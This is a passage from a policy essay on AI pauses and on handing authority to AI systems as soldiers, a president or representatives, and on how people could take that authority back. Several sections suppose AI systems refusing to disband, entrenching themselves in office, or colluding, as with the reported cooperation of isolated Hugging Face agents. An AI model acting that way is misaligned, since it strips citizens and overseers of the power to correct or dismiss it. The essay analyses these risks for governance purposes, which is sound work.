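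A few weeks may be enough to repair software but not to answer the hardest questions about succession. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks at least one of several serious problems will probably remain unsolved without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. For example, people may need to understand consciousness before they know how to treat AI systems well, and the economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power whatever anyone does. If he is right, a pause short enough to keep its enforcers from becoming entrenched may be too short to achieve its purpose.

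Others have proposed options between a company's own decision and a worldwide ban. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers respond together when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. Companies would agree in advance on what triggers a pause. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario, running to 2040, in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

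Alexander thinks a coordinated pause would be best but probably won't happen. As thezvi summarises his argument, people should therefore also prepare for the race to continue, and want the companies in it to take alignment seriously. If the careful companies dropped out altogether, the careless ones would build the AI. A company that pauses for six weeks and then rejoins the race avoids that problem but does little to slow the race.

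### Authority that people could take back

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, distinguishes two kinds of handoff to AI. In a decision-handoff, AI systems make decisions on their own, or nearly so. In a trust-handoff, people trust AI systems not to betray them, though the systems could. Someone could accept the first and refuse the second. For example, a city might let software set bus timetables without human approval, but keep staff who could switch it off and write the timetables themselves.

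Alexander arranges his proposals for AI government from weakest to strongest: AI armies loyal to democracy, an AI president, and AI representatives for citizens. The armies are the weakest proposal, but the authority they are given may be the hardest to take back.

Suppose a country has replaced its soldiers with machines that refuse to take part in a coup. Later, parliament decides that the machines have misunderstood democracy, perhaps because they treat an ordinary change to the voting system as a coup. Somebody then needs the power to retrain them, or the mistake is permanent. But if the president has that power, he can also retrain them to obey him alone.

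A possible solution is to give voters control. Alexander mentions a system in which 51% of them must approve every military order with private digital keys, but doubts that anyone would implement it. Voters could more easily use such keys once every few years to decide whether to keep the machines. But if the machines refused to disband, a country with no other soldiers could force them only if it had kept a way to disable them that they couldn't block.

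An AI president looks easier to remove, because voters can choose someone else at the next election. But Alexander imagines this president in a country that already has AI soldiers, so an election could remove it only if those soldiers enforced its defeat. The president would also be charismatic and much cleverer than its rivals, so it might win every election either because it governed well or because nobody could argue against it effectively. Voters might find it hard to tell which.

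The representatives are the easiest to overrule, at least one at a time. It would be harder for everyone to overrule theirs at once, because the laws might depend on bargains between representatives that no human had followed. Citizens could still vote to abolish the system, but they would then have to run a country whose laws they didn't understand.

In all three proposals, people can no longer revoke the AI's authority once they need its help to dismiss it. They might need its soldiers, its advice or its knowledge of how the government works. A constitution that allows dismissal isn't enough if people can get any one of these only from the AI.

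### Keeping the ability to govern

Even if AI rulers were willing to hand back power, there might be nobody able to take it. A 2026 post about civilisational handoff on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that AI systems might well return decisions to humans, and that people shouldn't dismantle their decision-making institutions in the meantime. A reader replied that this is probably not enough, because institutions can formally survive after the people in them have forgotten how to do the job.

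In the post, humans stay busy after a handoff by answering the AI systems' questions, reviewing their proposals and telling them about human values. The reader objects that reviewing someone else's plan is different from making one. A minister who approves an AI's budget gets practice at judging budgets, but not at finding the options, deciding under pressure or seeing the decision through. Yet she can judge a budget well only because she, or someone who taught her, once had to write one. People also tend to delegate the most difficult decisions first, which are the ones that build judgement.

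People might not notice the decline, since officials could go on writing sensible comments long after they had lost the ability to produce the work themselves. The problem is worse if the AI governs well, because no failure exposes the loss and paying humans to practise jobs that machines do better looks like a waste of money.

People might not need to match the AI's skill at governing to replace it. Citizens could swap one AI system for another from a different developer, much as shareholders replace a company's managers. This is a good reply if the two systems are independent. The Hugging Face agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, yet hundreds of them cooperated, so a country would be unwise to assume that its spare AI would take the humans' side. Keeping some people who can do the essential work, even slowly and rather badly, would be safer.

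The reader leaves open how to maintain such skills. Governments could hold regular exercises, as emergency planners do, for instance by having officials run a tax office or a region without AI for a month each year. The results would also show voters how dependent on AI they had become.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz thinks the middle options are either worse than handover or too unstable to last, so he would rather nobody built superintelligent AI at all.

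Competition makes the objection plausible. Companies that pause lose ground to those that don't, and OpenAI's Dean Ball describes a pressure under which organisations that keep humans involved lose to those that remove them. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon has observed that whatever organisations set out to do, they end up speeding the arrival of advanced AI and giving more of themselves to it. Mowshowitz also argues, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei's strategy feeds the race, because by trying to lead in both capability and safety, Anthropic pushes its rivals to compete on both. He considers Anthropic's idea of good safety still woefully inadequate.

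The best reply is that a middle option only has to last long enough to leave people better placed for the next decision. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues for slowing down on roughly these grounds. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He wants to slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to slow down again later, when it matters. A two-year pause would be worthwhile if, by its end, inspectors knew how to monitor data centres and governments had agreed on when to stop again.

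Competition would also threaten the option Mowshowitz prefers. If companies and states can't keep to a two-year pause, they are unlikely to keep to a permanent ban on superintelligence. A ban might be more stable in one respect, because "never build it" is a clearer rule than "build it slowly and carefully". But governments would have to enforce either rule. According to Ruxandra Teslo, some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If so, they might comply with a rule that also bound their competitors.

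This reply works better for pauses than for delegation. When a pause collapses, people can often resume racing to build AI with whatever they have learned, although they may also face cheaper chips and more secret projects. They can't try again after revocable delegation collapses, because it has become a handover. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore a strong reason not to begin by delegating control of armies or national governments.

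### Conditions for a better middle option

A strong precautionary rule would forbid both candidates. A pause might end too early and be followed by a takeover, or its enforcers might never leave. Delegation might become permanent without anyone noticing, or the people who could switch off the AI might use that power to rule. Each of these is a plausible route to catastrophe, and the rule asks for nothing more. Amodei himself says that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero. Someone who supports a middle option has to compare risks, and four features would improve the comparison:

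- A review date, after which any new power lapses unless an elected legislature renews it. This applies to inspectors during a pause and to AI systems that hold public office.
- Narrow powers. Inspectors could enter large data centres but not read private messages, and an AI that ran the hospitals would have no say over the police.
- Outside verification, by people whom the company or government can't dismiss and who may publish what they find. OpenAI's unverified repairs would not meet this condition.
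- Retained human skill, so that people can run essential services, inspect AI systems and carry out a dismissal without help from the system they are dismissing.

These features can conflict. Inspectors with very narrow powers may miss a secret project. A review date protects people from permanent enforcement, but if the pause lapses on that date, the race may resume at full speed. Governments could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what follows, such as the waiting periods that Amodei proposes. If Dai is right that some problems need decades of research, the pause would have to be renewed many times, and each renewal would give the enforcers a chance to argue that they are still indispensable.

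A review date also means little if nobody has ever refused a renewal. Governments could test this while the stakes are low, by giving an AI system authority over something modest, such as a city's parking permits, and taking it back on the agreed date even if it has done the job well.
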